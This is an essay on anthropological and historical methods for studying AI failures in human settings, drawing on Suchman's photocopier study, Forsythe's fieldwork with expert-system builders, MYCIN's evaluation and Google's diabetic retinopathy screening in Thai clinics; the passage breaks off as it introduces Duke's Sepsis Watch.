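# Anthropological and historical methods for studying how AI succeeds or fails among people

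## What anthropologists and historians do, and what it means for AI to fail at the human level

Anthropologists study how groups of people live and work, mostly by spending long periods among them. Historians study past events, mostly through the documents people and institutions left behind. Both now study artificial intelligence (AI), and they usually focus on the people around a system, such as the staff who use or avoid it and the managers and engineers who decided it was good enough.

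An invented case shows why those people matter. A hospital buys software that predicts which patients will fall while getting out of bed. In testing on old records, the software identified nine of every ten patients who later fell. On the ward, each warning requires a nurse to fit a pressure mat that sounds an alarm when the patient gets up, but the ward has four mats and the software issues about eleven warnings a night. So the nurses decide for themselves who gets a mat, as they did before, and dismiss the other warnings. One new nurse stops checking on patients who have no warning. A year later, the software is as accurate as it was in testing, but the number of falls has not changed.

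This is a failure at the human level, meaning one that arises from how people and organisations use, adapt, trust or ignore a system, regardless of its test scores. The definition covers the hospital's budget for mats as well as what the nurses did.

Real cases can look similar. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) describes two fatal crashes of autonomous vehicles on public test drives. By its account, US accident investigators found that both vehicles had appropriate safety features and that the crashes happened because the human operators rarely used them, or used them hesitantly. This account is second-hand, and a fieldworker would start by asking why the operators acted this way. Some safety researchers distinguish "work-as-imagined", the written instructions, from "work-as-done", what staff do on an ordinary day. *Coming to Grips*, a study of nurses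 and physical restraints on a neurological ward, compared the two over more than two years of ethnographic work.

### Fieldwork, step by step

In ethnography, a researcher spends a long time among the members of a group, takes notes, and writes an account of how they live or work. The main technique is participant observation, which means taking part in an activity while observing it. Howell (2018), in *Ethnography*, describes this as a paradox, since nobody can participate fully and watch from a distance at once. Anthropologists accept the paradox because what people say they do often differs from what they do. The difference need not involve lying. Oregon State University's *Participant Observation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a person who says they would never discriminate by race but whose behaviour suggests otherwise.

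Researchers begin by choosing a site, rarely because it is typical. *Caring for the patient, caring for the record* studied electronic records in two urban British general practices. It gained access through doctors who worked there, and openly put the "opportunity to learn" ahead of typicality. Some subjects have no single site. When Howell studied transnational adoption in Norway, there was no community to settle in, so she interviewed officials and parents, read old laws and treaties, and travelled with adoptive families. AI often has no single site either, and part of what matters happens inside software that nobody in the room can see. A 2026 conference panel listed by NomadIT invited new methods for this reason.

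Researchers next need access and consent, which usually take a series of negotiations. In the British practices, every member of staff had to agree in writing before the study could go ahead, and each could still refuse to let the researchers shadow, interview or quote them. In *Translating restrictive law into practice*, on health care for asylum seekers in Germany, the anthropologist asked managers, nurses, physicians and patients in turn and left the room whenever someone said no. A Canadian protocol for research in care homes, *Study protocol for the translating research in elder care (TREC)*, let staff read the observer's notes on request or have the note-taking stopped. These protections are right, but they also weaken the evidence, because the people who refuse are probably not a random selection. AI companies can refuse at an earlier stage. *Nose to Glass* (2020), a paper calling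 for ethnography inside AI laboratories, warned that powerful institutions have gatekeepers who can keep researchers out entirely.

Once inside, the researcher helps with the work. *'I Used to Fight with Them but Now I Have Stopped!'* describes nine months of fieldwork in the maternity department of a Ghanaian hospital, where the anthropologist helped nurses deliver babies and watched over patients. She then did a first analysis and went back for two more months to fill the gaps. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, sat in on its daily meetings and read its messages. Everyone knew about the double role. The researcher offered views when relevant but was not in charge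 of any part of the product.

Researchers turn all this into evidence by writing fieldnotes. The researcher on the chatbot team took brief notes during meetings and wrote them up the same day under fixed headings, including "Decision Points" and "Rationales". In *Direct observation methods*, a guide for health researchers, Fix, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn that someone who writes up late may fill gaps in memory with inaccurate details. They also recommend keeping description separate from interpretation. One of them puts every interpretive remark in square brackets, so that "the doctor frowned" stays separate from "[the doctor does not believe the patient]".

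Even careful notes record only part of a scene. *Writing Ethnographic Fieldnotes* (Emerson, 1995) includes notes by three students who each queued at a supermarket express checkout in Los Angeles. One wrote about the spacing of people and groceries, and another about her own small courtesies with the plastic divider. The third began with himself and then focused on a talkative customer. The students visited different shops, but Emerson's point that there is no single correct description would hold even if they had visited the same one.

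Interviews tend to work best late, when the researcher knows what to ask. On the chatbot team, they came near the end, lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, and drew on events in the notes. The researcher then codes the notes and transcripts, which means attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into broader themes. "Loss of ownership", for instance, was one label for what the teaching experts said about handing over their knowledge. One person led this analysis in discussion with co-authors, and the team did not measure whether a second coder would have applied the same labels.

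Being present turned up, among other things, a detail that a survey might well have missed. The developers had collected just over 130 practice dialogues with 18 experts, found them too few, and generated 1,000 synthetic ones to train the chatbot. They didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, so they looked only at what the trained model produced.

The last step is to look for cases that do not fit, which Fix and colleagues call negative instances. These are things that should have happened and didn't, or that surprised the observer. In the invented ward, a fieldworker might conclude that the nurses clear warnings because they distrust the software. She then searches her notes for nights when they acted on every warning and finds three, all when the ward next door had lent its mats. The shortage of mats now explains more of the nurses' behavior than she thought, and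 distrust much less.

Anthropologists disagree with nearly everyone else about how long fieldwork must take. Howell holds that interviews and focus groups are no substitute for "twenty-four hour / twenty months" of informed hanging around. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, puts normal fieldwork at one to three years and concedes that this is impractical for AI work. Health researchers often have weeks, and *Ethnographic research as an evolving method for supporting healthcare improvement skills*, a review, records the worry that rapid versions dilute the method. In a 2024 commentary on ethnographies of AI, the anthropologists van Voorst and Ahlin take a middle position. They accept a short stay if the fieldwork is committed, and they ask for trusting relationships between researchers and participants and for attention to "subtle, ambiguous, or absent-present data", which they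 consider crucial and often overlooked. On the ward, such data might include a warning screen that nobody mentions.

The chatbot study is hard to classify by that standard. Its 70.8 hours of observation average about six hours a week. If the researcher attended every scheduled meeting in a five-day week, meetings account for about 51 of those hours. The observations are good evidence of how a team decides things in meetings, but weaker evidence of what its members do at their desks.

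### Thick description

*Thick Description*, by the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz, is ethnographers' best-known account of what their notes are for. It borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A thin description covers only the movement, while a thick description also includes what the movement means to the people involved, so readers can tell a wink from a twitch, or from a third boy's parody of a wink.

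Geertz's famous case, which Schmer-Galunder retells, is the Balinese cockfight. Owners stake large sums at even odds, sometimes when one bird is plainly outmatched. These bets are a foolish way to make money, but they make sense once the observer learns that they are about allegiance and saving face.

On the invented ward, the software's log contains the entry "22:14, warning cleared". The nurse may have just checked the patient and found him asleep. She may have run out of mats, or be clearing the screen before the manager's morning count. An analyst who adds up cleared warnings counts these as one kind of act, but the hospital would need a different remedy for each. A thick description can be wrong, and critics within anthropology have long wanted more objective standards for it. A reader who was never on the ward can judge it only by the quoted detail and the cases that did not fit.

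### The observer's effect on the site

People may behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Fix and colleagues think this worry is overdone. They cite a study of consultations between physicians and patients that found only a limited effect, and say they have watched hospital staff roll their eyes, disparage patients and eat in sterile areas. They also argue that if watching people were enough to change their behavior, hospitals could post observers wherever there was a problem. This is a fair reply to the claim that observation makes all findings unreliable, but it doesn't show that staff hid nothing, since observers can only report what they saw.

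Emerson rejects the idea of contamination altogether, because he considers the way people treat a newcomer to be a finding. When a village adopts a fieldworker as a sister, it shows her how kinship works there. This argument is persuasive for kinship, but less so when the researcher knows more than the hosts about the subject of the study. The researcher on the chatbot team had worked extensively on evaluating language models, and the study was about how the team evaluated one. Holding back in meetings reduces the researcher's influence on the team but doesn't remove it.

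Ethnographers therefore report who they are, what they knew beforehand and whose side they are on. *Going home?*, a study of decisions about discharging people with dementia from hospital, states that its researchers stood clearly on the side of those people's rights and dignity, and that their main observer was new to such wards. The discipline's past explains much of this custom. Schmer-Galunder writes that anthropology built its most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration, and in the 1980s critics inside the field attacked older ethnographies for posing as objective. Howell thinks the critics went too far, since fieldworkers are more often at the mercy of their hosts than in power over them. A statement of position helps readers judge which way a study may be biased, but not by how much.

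### Working from an archive

An archive is any set of records kept from the time of the events, such as memos, minutes, emails, logs and testimony. The people who wrote them were not writing for the researcher, so there is no observer's effect, though they were always writing for somebody. Suppose a historian studies the falls software fifteen years later, after the ward has closed.

She first has to work out who would have produced records. Buying software produces a tender and committee minutes, and a fall leads to an incident form and sometimes a lawsuit. Some of the papers will be in the hospital's store, others in court files or a retired manager's garage. If the hospital is a public body, she may have a legal right to see its records, but the company that sold the software can usually refuse to share its own.

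For each document she asks who wrote it, and for whom. The seller wrote its test report for a committee deciding whether to buy. A nurse filled in the incident form knowing that her manager would read it. Either document can mislead without containing a false sentence. The seller can leave out how many mats a ward would need, and the nurse can mention that the software gave no warning but not that nobody had looked in since midnight.

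Dates matter because they help establish what people knew and when. An undated slide about the shortage of mats is damning if someone presented it before the purchase, but much less so if a lawyer prepared it after the first claim. Historians date such documents from details in their contents, such as a job title or a software version. They are wary of file timestamps, which can change when someone copies or resaves a file.

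Then she compares sources and checks that they are independent. The figure of nine in ten may turn up in the tender, the board minutes and the local newspaper. If all three took it from the seller's report, she has only one source. The incident forms are a better check, because the nurses who wrote them had never seen that report.

Finally, she looks for what is missing. Four months of minutes may be absent because the committee did not meet, because the hospital routinely destroys old papers, or because somebody removed them. A gap counts as evidence only if there is reason to think the record once existed. Some things are also never written down. The nurses decided by word of mouth who got a mat, so the archive may contain no record of the practice that explains the whole failure.

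Oral history, which records people's accounts of events they took part in, can sometimes recover a practice like that. But Fix and colleagues distrust notes that are weeks old, and oral historians work with memories that are decades old, from people who know how events turned out. Where they can, oral historians check these memories against dated documents. Process tracing is a more formal way of checking claims against records. It tests rival explanations of one case by asking which records we would expect to find if each were true.

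### What one case can establish

Most of these studies document one case or a handful. A single well-documented case can show that a mechanism exists and how it works. A researcher who watches nurses share out four mats among eleven warnings has shown that an accurate tool can fail in this way, which refutes the claim that accuracy is enough. The case also suggests remedies, either more mats or software that ranks its warnings so that the top four get one.

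A study of a few sites cannot establish how common a mechanism is. If 37 per cent of wards had a problem, a researcher who picked three wards at random would still find it in all three about one time in twenty. Field sites are not picked at random either, because researchers go where someone lets them in or where they have heard of something interesting. Choosing contrasting sites can instead help show whether a mechanism is peculiar to one place. The German study took two "maximally different" cases, and a mechanism that appears in both is less likely to be a local peculiarity.

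Fieldwork can also miss rare events, as Fix and colleagues warn. A fieldworker who spends sixty nights on a ward has about a 6 per cent chance of witnessing something that happens on one night in a thousand. Archives are therefore often the only way to study accidents.

### The formal methods

AI developers mostly rely on other kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems; the hospital's test on old records was a small one. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Benchmarks give a rate with a known denominator, here nine in ten, which a field study lacks, but they usually measure the system by itself. In 2024, Oduro and Kneese called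 capability tests the dominant form of safety evaluation. They also described a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers to add two further layers, one for how people interact with a system and one for its effects on society. A safety case could in principle draw on all of these. For the falls software, it would have to show that a nurse fits a mat after each warning, and the evidence for that would have to come from the ward.

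## The first field studies of AI: photocopiers and expert systems

An expert system is a program that stores what specialists know about a narrow subject, usually as if-then rules, and applies those rules to particular cases. Researchers had several working by the 1970s, and in the 1980s companies sold them as one of the first commercial forms of AI. Expert systems were also among the first AI systems that anthropologists watched people build and use. Their builders left detailed records, so both fieldwork and archives document this generation of technology.

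### A self-explanatory photocopier

By the early 1980s Xerox was selling photocopiers with more functions than most people could use. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains that this was bad for business because the three or four functions customers did manage to use were also available on rival machines. Longer instructions risked overwhelming people. The company then tried a computer-based "expert help system", meant to display each instruction when the user needed it.

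Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied what happened when people used a Xerox photocopier. She reported the results in her 1985 thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions*, which became a book in 1987. Customers had complained that the copier was "too complicated", and its designers could not see why. Suchman began with ordinary fieldwork, spending about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers use the copier with only written instructions. They were visibly confused, and so was she. Notes are little help in working out the cause of a problem afterwards if the observer could not follow it at the time, so she decided that she needed video.

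For the filmed sessions, she chose tasks that had caused trouble in the offices, gave them to people who had never used the help system, and left those people alone with it. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because two people doing a job together tell each other what they think is going on.

The help system began by asking users about their originals and the copies they wanted. It used the answers to select a procedure, which it presented one step at a time. Sensors registered a few physical changes, such as a cover closing or a page entering the feeder. After each change, the software went to the last step of the procedure, checked whether its preconditions held, and worked backwards to the step that still needed doing. This could work very well. When one pair decided to redo a copy at a smaller size while their document was still on the glass with the cover closed, the software skipped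 the placement instructions and went straight to the Start button.

The software kept no history of what people had done. To make two-sided copies of a bound document, people first had to make a loose copy of every page, then make the two-sided copies from those. When one pair had finished the loose copy and wanted to carry on, the display showed the instruction to open the copier for the bound document again. One of them opened and closed part of the machine and said, "Maybe it'll think we're done." They were able to continue after they returned to the opening questions and answered that the document was not bound.

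### Four copies of page one

Suchman transcribed the videotapes in four columns. One outer column recorded what the users said and did that the machine's sensors could not detect, and the other gave the designers' reason for each of the machine's responses. The middle two recorded everything that passed between the people and the machine. In one session, two people wanted four copies of a loose document of several pages. This copier took all the pages together in its feeder, whereas older machines took them one at a time on the glass. The table summarizes what happened.

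| What the users said and did | What the sensors registered | What the machine displayed | The designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They put in only the first page, apparently without reading the instruction to load them all | A document in the feeder | Press Start | The originals are in place |
| One asked, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the display | Someone had pressed Start | The copies are ready; remove the originals | The job is complete |
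| She took out page one, asked whether the display was telling her to put the next page in yet, and put in page two | The feeder emptied and then filled again | Remove the copies, then once more remove the originals | There is still a document in the feeder |
| She said that she had moved the original and put in the second one | Nothing new | No change | The feeder must be empty before the job can end |

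The user was now waiting for the copier, and the copier was waiting for her input. She thought she was starting the second page, but the software had registered the job as a success and was still at its final step. Anyone who knew the copier and overheard her question about "four of the first" would have corrected her at once. But the copier had no access to her question, which was in the first column, and the display was so brief that she could read it as a yes.

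If I tell you what to do and then go on to the next step, you will assume that you did the first one correctly. Suchman's users expected the same of the copier, even when it was repeating an instruction. Several closed an entire hinged unit when the instruction referred to a small cover inside it. Closing the unit returned the machine to its starting state, so it again displayed the instruction for opening the unit, and one pair took this as the next step. Suchman retells an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that shows how strong this habit is. A counsellor answered students' yes-or-no questions at random, and the students still found consistent advice in the answers.

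Suchman agrees that it is easy to imagine a test for the page-one failure, such as checking whether the feeder holds more than one page. But she argues that the test is a substitute for hearing the users talk, which is how observers learned what the users wanted, and that other versions of the problem will be harder to test for. I think she is right, because someone still has to foresee each misunderstanding before writing a test for it.

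### Plans as maps

Suchman traced the trouble to how researchers in AI and cognitive science understood plans. They treated a plan as something in a person's head that directs what the person does, so a machine that knows the user's plan can interpret what the user does. She argued that a plan is closer to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, and people following instructions likewise look at what is in front of them to work out what the words refer to. The copier's software had a plan of the user's task, but its sensors gave it very little information about the situation the user was in.

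She accepts that people plan, though her argument is easy to misread as denying it. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes a later interview in which she says that "plans are useful in all sorts of ways" but that people must actively apply them to their circumstances.

The videotapes support part of this argument better than the rest. They show that the designers' assumption was wrong for this machine, because following the instructions was not the same as being at the step where the software placed the user. They cannot show how often the assumption failed, because Suchman chose difficult tasks and first-time users. They also don't settle what plans are, since someone could accept every transcript and still hold that people carry out plans, only richer ones than the copier's. Suchman's case against that view rests mostly on earlier sociology, and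 she called her interest in the question "admittedly and unabashedly" partisan. Even so, Anderson, writing on ethnography and system design, judged that no other study had done as much to show what fieldwork could offer designers.

### What the builders left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in laboratories where people built expert systems, as some fieldworkers now do in AI companies. *Studying Those Who Study Us*, published after she died in 1997, collects her essays.

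The builders of expert systems called their work knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by a Stanford group, defines it as mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. An engineer questioned the expert, wrote down rules, and tested them on cases. This method treats knowledge as something an expert has and can state. Forsythe, like most anthropologists, thought that much knowledge is tacit, or belongs to a group of colleagues, and appears only in what people do.

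Forsythe found a similar omission when the builders described their own jobs. They saw designing and writing programs as real work, but tended not to mention meetings, teaching and the other tasks that kept a laboratory going, though these filled much of their time. She argued that people who leave the social part out of their own work are unlikely to notice when a doctor does the same, so the program lacks it too. She thought this helped to explain the "knowledge cliff", the builders' name for the way an expert system could do well inside its subject and fail abruptly just outside it.

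The builders regarded the cliff as a purely technical problem, and they had some evidence for this. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey examined MYCIN, the Stanford group's program for advising doctors on infections. He concluded that its rules left out the strategy behind them and the disease models that justified them, and he proposed making both explicit. In a retrospective, the group admitted that the rules used one form for very different things. Streptomycin can cause deafness, which is a causal fact, while a higher rate of some infection among left-handed people at one hospital may be pure chance, but a program reading the rules could not tell the two kinds apart. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an MIT course paper, argues that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers, when the restrictive languages they had to write in caused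 much of the problem.

Forsythe replied that the technical explanation was incomplete, because the builders' unstated assumptions also shaped what went into the systems. I think she was right, although Clancey shows that builders could see large omissions without an anthropologist's help. His remedy was to write more down, which helps with strategy that a doctor can state but not with what the doctor has never put into words. Roy points out that the languages were restrictive, but somebody had chosen them. James Fleck also challenged Forsythe's portrait of the engineers, and her collected essays include both his response and her answer.

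Forsythe had her own chance to do better in a three-year project to build a system that would educate migraine patients. It would take their history before an appointment and afterwards answer their questions in everyday language. The team observed explanations in clinics and interviewed patients and physicians. *Using ethnography to build a working system* (Forsythe 1992) describes the first year, when fieldwork on what people with migraine wanted to know had already called some of the design assumptions into question. Her later essay on the project examines the cultural assumptions that stayed hidden in the design. Although the team intended the system for patients, it still largely reflected physicians' ideas of what needed explaining. So having a fieldworker on the team, with good data and colleagues who had invited her, was not enough to keep those assumptions out.

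### MYCIN's scores and its absence from the wards

The Stanford group began work on MYCIN in 1972. A doctor answered the program's questions about a patient, and it worked backwards from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. It considered 120 organisms that might have caused the infection, then recommended drugs. It could also answer questions about its reasoning.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared it with clinicians on cases of acute meningitis, where a doctor has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the cause. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a teaching summary, gives the design and the results. MYCIN and eight people prescribed for ten cases, and eight judges marked each prescription as acceptable or not, which makes 80 judgments per prescriber. MYCIN scored 65 per cent. Five members of the Stanford faculty scored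 between about 40 and 60, a postdoctoral fellow 60, a senior resident 45 and a student 30. (The summary prints these figures under a maximum of 80, as if they were points. They are percentages, so MYCIN had 52 approvals.)

MYCIN led the best of the faculty by only a few judgments. Ten cases are too few to show that it prescribed better, but they are enough to show that it was in the specialists' range. The low scores all round mean that specialists often rejected each other's choices, so a program could be as good as anyone available and still have no chance of reaching 100 per cent.

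No ward ever used MYCIN. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reports that the group set out to build something that "could and would be used in hospitals and private practice" and intended to test it on the wards. The group never ran that test, and in 1978 it retired the knowledge base on infections despite the good results. The chapter attributes this to "unanticipated lessons regarding clinical implementation". Textbooks usually name three obstacles: MYCIN covered little besides blood infections and meningitis, it needed more computing power than most hospitals could afford, and doctors disliked typing answers at a terminal.

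The people who wrote the chapter had built the program and were addressing others who might build one, so they had a motive to present an abandoned plan as a lesson learned. But they volunteered that they had dropped the ward test, which makes the admission more credible. The chapter also shows that the project could still count as a success, because its working hypothesis was that certain design choices were enough to produce a program that performed demonstrably well. Use on a ward was one of the medical goals, and Buchanan and Shortliffe say that medical and AI goals competed for the group's resources.

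MYCIN was never used on a ward, so the archive contains no observations of doctors accepting, ignoring or working around it. Accounts of the obstacles to its use are therefore informed judgments about what would have happened.

### The expert systems that companies bought

Many companies used expert systems, so their records can provide some evidence about use. Specialists were worried early. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrasted the "unrealistic expectations" around the field with what had happened in actual projects. (Suchman thanks Bobrow among her colleagues, so the two critiques were not entirely independent.) Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for systems in actual use and found few reports. But *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use.

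Timing explains some of the difference, since 97 per cent of the papers in the later survey had come out since 1986. But neither search measured how many systems lasted, because people who write a paper about a working system seldom write another when the company switches it off.

For *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) telephoned to ask what had become of commercial systems listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. Systems failed mostly because users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the handover from building to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Poor technical performance and poor returns were generally not the cause.

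This telephone survey is the strongest evidence that expert systems often failed for human reasons, because it followed up a list made before the outcomes were known. Its weakness is that it relied on people explaining, sometimes years later, why a project at their own company had ended, and "priorities changed" is a comfortable explanation to remember. A few weeks of fieldwork in some of those offices might have shown the specific reasons behind that answer.

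### Which explanations have aged

The technology of the time limited the copier's sensors. A copier with a microphone and a current language model could have picked up the question about page one and probably understood it. Hospitals now have computers on every ward, and nobody has to write out a model's medical knowledge rule by rule. Forsythe's point about tacit knowledge is also weaker now, because models learn from large amounts of text in which experts reveal things they would never have thought to tell a knowledge engineer. But that text still leaves out what experts never write down.

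Suchman's account of why the user misread the display has aged much less. The user took the next instruction as confirmation because people treat each other's responses that way, and a fluent reply gives her more reason to do so than a line on a copier's screen did. A machine with better hearing also would not help a user who works alone and says nothing. Gill's findings hardly involve the technology, and developers still leave and companies still change their plans.

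MYCIN's evaluation scored the program's prescriptions, but a hospital also has to decide who consults the program, at what point in the shift, and what happens when a senior doctor disagrees with it. Later fieldworkers in hospitals call this fitting of a new system into existing routines "repair work", and the judges did not score it. The same evaluation would have this limit today, even with a far better program.

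## Fieldwork in hospitals and clinics

By the late 2010s, some hospitals and clinics were using deep learning, in which software learns from large numbers of examples. Fieldworkers could watch it in use, whereas nobody could watch doctors use MYCIN on a ward. Their fullest record comes from Thailand, where researchers tested a Google program on stored images, watched nurses use it, and measured its accuracy on patients.

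### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. In 2013 Thailand began a national programme that aimed to screen at least 60 per cent of people with diabetes in each region. It reached fewer than half of them each year, according to Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. They attribute this partly to a shortage of people trained to read the images. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok.

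Nurses therefore did much of the work. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how they did it before and after the software arrived. A nurse photographed the patient's retina and sent the picture to a specialist, usually elsewhere. Nurses emailed pictures that looked normal in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically took another week or two. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking pictures by instant message, hoping for a quick reply, but replies usually took days. Most nurses could tell that something was wrong but not how serious it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said.

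Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Besides faster results, the nurses hoped to get better at reading the images by comparing their own readings with the software's, and to use its results as proof when doctors dismissed what they said.

### The test on stored images

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran the software on 29,943 images from the national programme. They excluded 4,595, about 15 per cent, because the software, the local grader or both had rated them too poor to grade. On the rest, the software caught 97 per cent of the images that showed disease serious enough to refer. The local graders, a mix of doctors, nurses and technicians, had caught 74 per cent. The software raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of the images without such disease, compared with 2 per cent for the graders.

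Both detection rates are probably too high. A panel of retinal specialists supplied the correct answers but mostly looked at images on which the software and the grader disagreed, so it would have missed most of the cases where both were wrong. The team then had the panel check a sample of the images on which the two had agreed, and adjusted the rates accordingly. The software's rate fell to 86 per cent and the graders' to 61.

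The team also warned that leaving out the ungradable images might have made the software look better than it was. They called for research on what camera operators would do if they learned immediately that a picture was unusable.

### What happened to the rejected images

Tests on stored images leave unusable pictures out of the calculation, but in a clinic the patient is still in the room. Beede's team, who worked for Google, visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months, watching screenings and interviewing nurses. They visited regularly but did not live on site, so Howell would probably not call this fieldwork, but it was long enough to see what the nurses did with patients whose pictures were unusable.

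The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the software had been trained on high-quality scans. It did not grade images below a set standard because blurs and dark areas can hide disease. At first, the study's rules required every patient with a rejected image to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

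The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload each picture over their internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". Connection problems sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments, according to *Adding a human perspective to AI*, a summary of the research in the trade magazine NZ Optics.

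The nurses developed workarounds, unofficial ways of getting work done despite a system or rule. They retook or edited pictures that the software had rejected. NZ Optics reports that some nurses advised patients against joining the study because a referral on the spot could require time and money they didn't have. This protected patients, but it also kept some people away from a test that might have found disease. An edited picture may pass the software's check and still not show what the specialist needs to see.

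Nurses were especially frustrated when they believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. They were probably right about most of these patients, because 88 per cent of the images in the 2019 test showed no disease or only a mild form. But the software often judged image quality correctly. When its assessment in that test differed from the local graders' on whether an image was good enough to grade for retinopathy, specialists agreed with the software's assessment in 71 per cent of the cases they reviewed. So a nurse could be right that a patient was healthy even when the picture was too poor to confirm it.

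Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel. This was sensible, but it took up specialists' time, and the shortage of specialists was the main reason for wanting the software.

Google's researchers were studying their own employer's product, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems. That makes their account of the rejected images and slow connections easier to believe. Their evidence of benefits deserves more caution. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the software, but this was one nurse, and the interviewers worked for the company that supplied it.

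### Accurate software in a slow clinic

The third study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured the software's accuracy on patients as they came in to nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The researchers screened 7,940 patients for inclusion and analysed 7,651. For disease that threatened a patient's sight, the software was 94.7 per cent accurate. Retina specialists, who read every image as a safety measure, were 93.5 per cent accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The software caught 91.4 per cent of cases of this disease, while the specialists caught 84.8 per cent.

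Beede's team worked alongside a prospective study of the same software, very probably this one. So the software seems to have matched specialists in the same programme where nurses were complaining about it, and during much the same period.

A hypothetical clinic shows how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 120 of them have disease serious enough to refer, which is close to the proportion in the 2019 images. The software rejects the pictures of one person in five, whether or not they are ill. That leaves 96 of the 120 with usable pictures, and the software catches 93 of them, or 97 per cent. The other 24 are among the 200 people whom the clinic sends to a specialist elsewhere. The software's sensitivity is 97 per cent however many of them travel, but if half of the 200 never go, the clinic finds only 105 of the 120, or about 88 per cent. Another 88 people make the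 trip and learn that they had nothing serious.

A test on stored images can measure the 97 per cent but not the trip. Researchers can learn about the trip, and why people might not make it, by watching nurses, though it would take far more than a few observers to establish how often the software is right. The 2022 study came closest to covering both because it used real patients in clinics. In that study, 31.5 per cent of patients were referred, but this figure combines those with retinopathy, unusable images and poor eyesight, so by itself it doesn't show how many had to travel because of a bad photograph.

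The fieldwork also affects how far the 94.7 per cent accuracy figure applies elsewhere. If nurses steered away the patients who would find travel hardest, those patients are missing from the study, and the figure does not show their absence. Specialists were also reading every image, and if this was the study that Beede's team worked alongside, its rules had changed in response to what the team saw. A clinic that installed the software without the specialists would be using it under conditions that the study did not test. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) conclude that anyone introducing such a system on a large scale must take workflows and local conditions into account.

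### The programme since the studies

Google has since licensed the software to other companies. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025), Jackie Wang, Google's director for Thailand, announced a plan for about one million screenings there over ten years, free to patients. Google had earlier described work with the Thai health ministry to bring the software into public hospitals through Perceptra.

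*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the software had provided more than a million screenings by March 2026. That total combines India, Thailand and Australia, so it can't be compared directly with the Thai target. It also doesn't show how many pictures the software rejected or how many patients reached a specialist. Google has also checked the software's accuracy since it went into use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined roughly 1 per cent of the photographs from an Indian eye hospital. Such checks can show whether accuracy has fallen, but the problems in the Thai clinics were mostly not about accuracy.

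A Thai trial described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation of an integrated system of artificial intelligence and referral tracking* combines AI screening with a system for following patients after referral. Rajavithi Hospital's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, a registry entry for a study that had not yet begun enrolling, describes a plan to cover 13 health districts and ask patients and staff how satisfied they are. A count of the patients who complete the trip after referral would replace the guess of one half in the invented clinic.

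Some of what Beede's team saw will soon be out of date, because faster connections would shorten the queues and better cameras would help with the pictures. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that, as in Thailand, primary care staff in an American health system struggled to take usable photographs, and that one of the people involved suggested robotic cameras. But better cameras would not shorten the journey for patients who need to see a specialist.

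### Sepsis Watch and repair work

Nurses in the Thai clinics operated the camera and saw the result, but nurses at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina had to persuade someone else to act on a system's output. A team at Duke built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates each emergency department patient's risk of developing sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Sepsis is treatable, but early diagnosis is critical and the condition is difficult to diagnose. Elish and Watkins studied how the hospital introduced the system, and the research institute Data & Society has published a summary of their findings.

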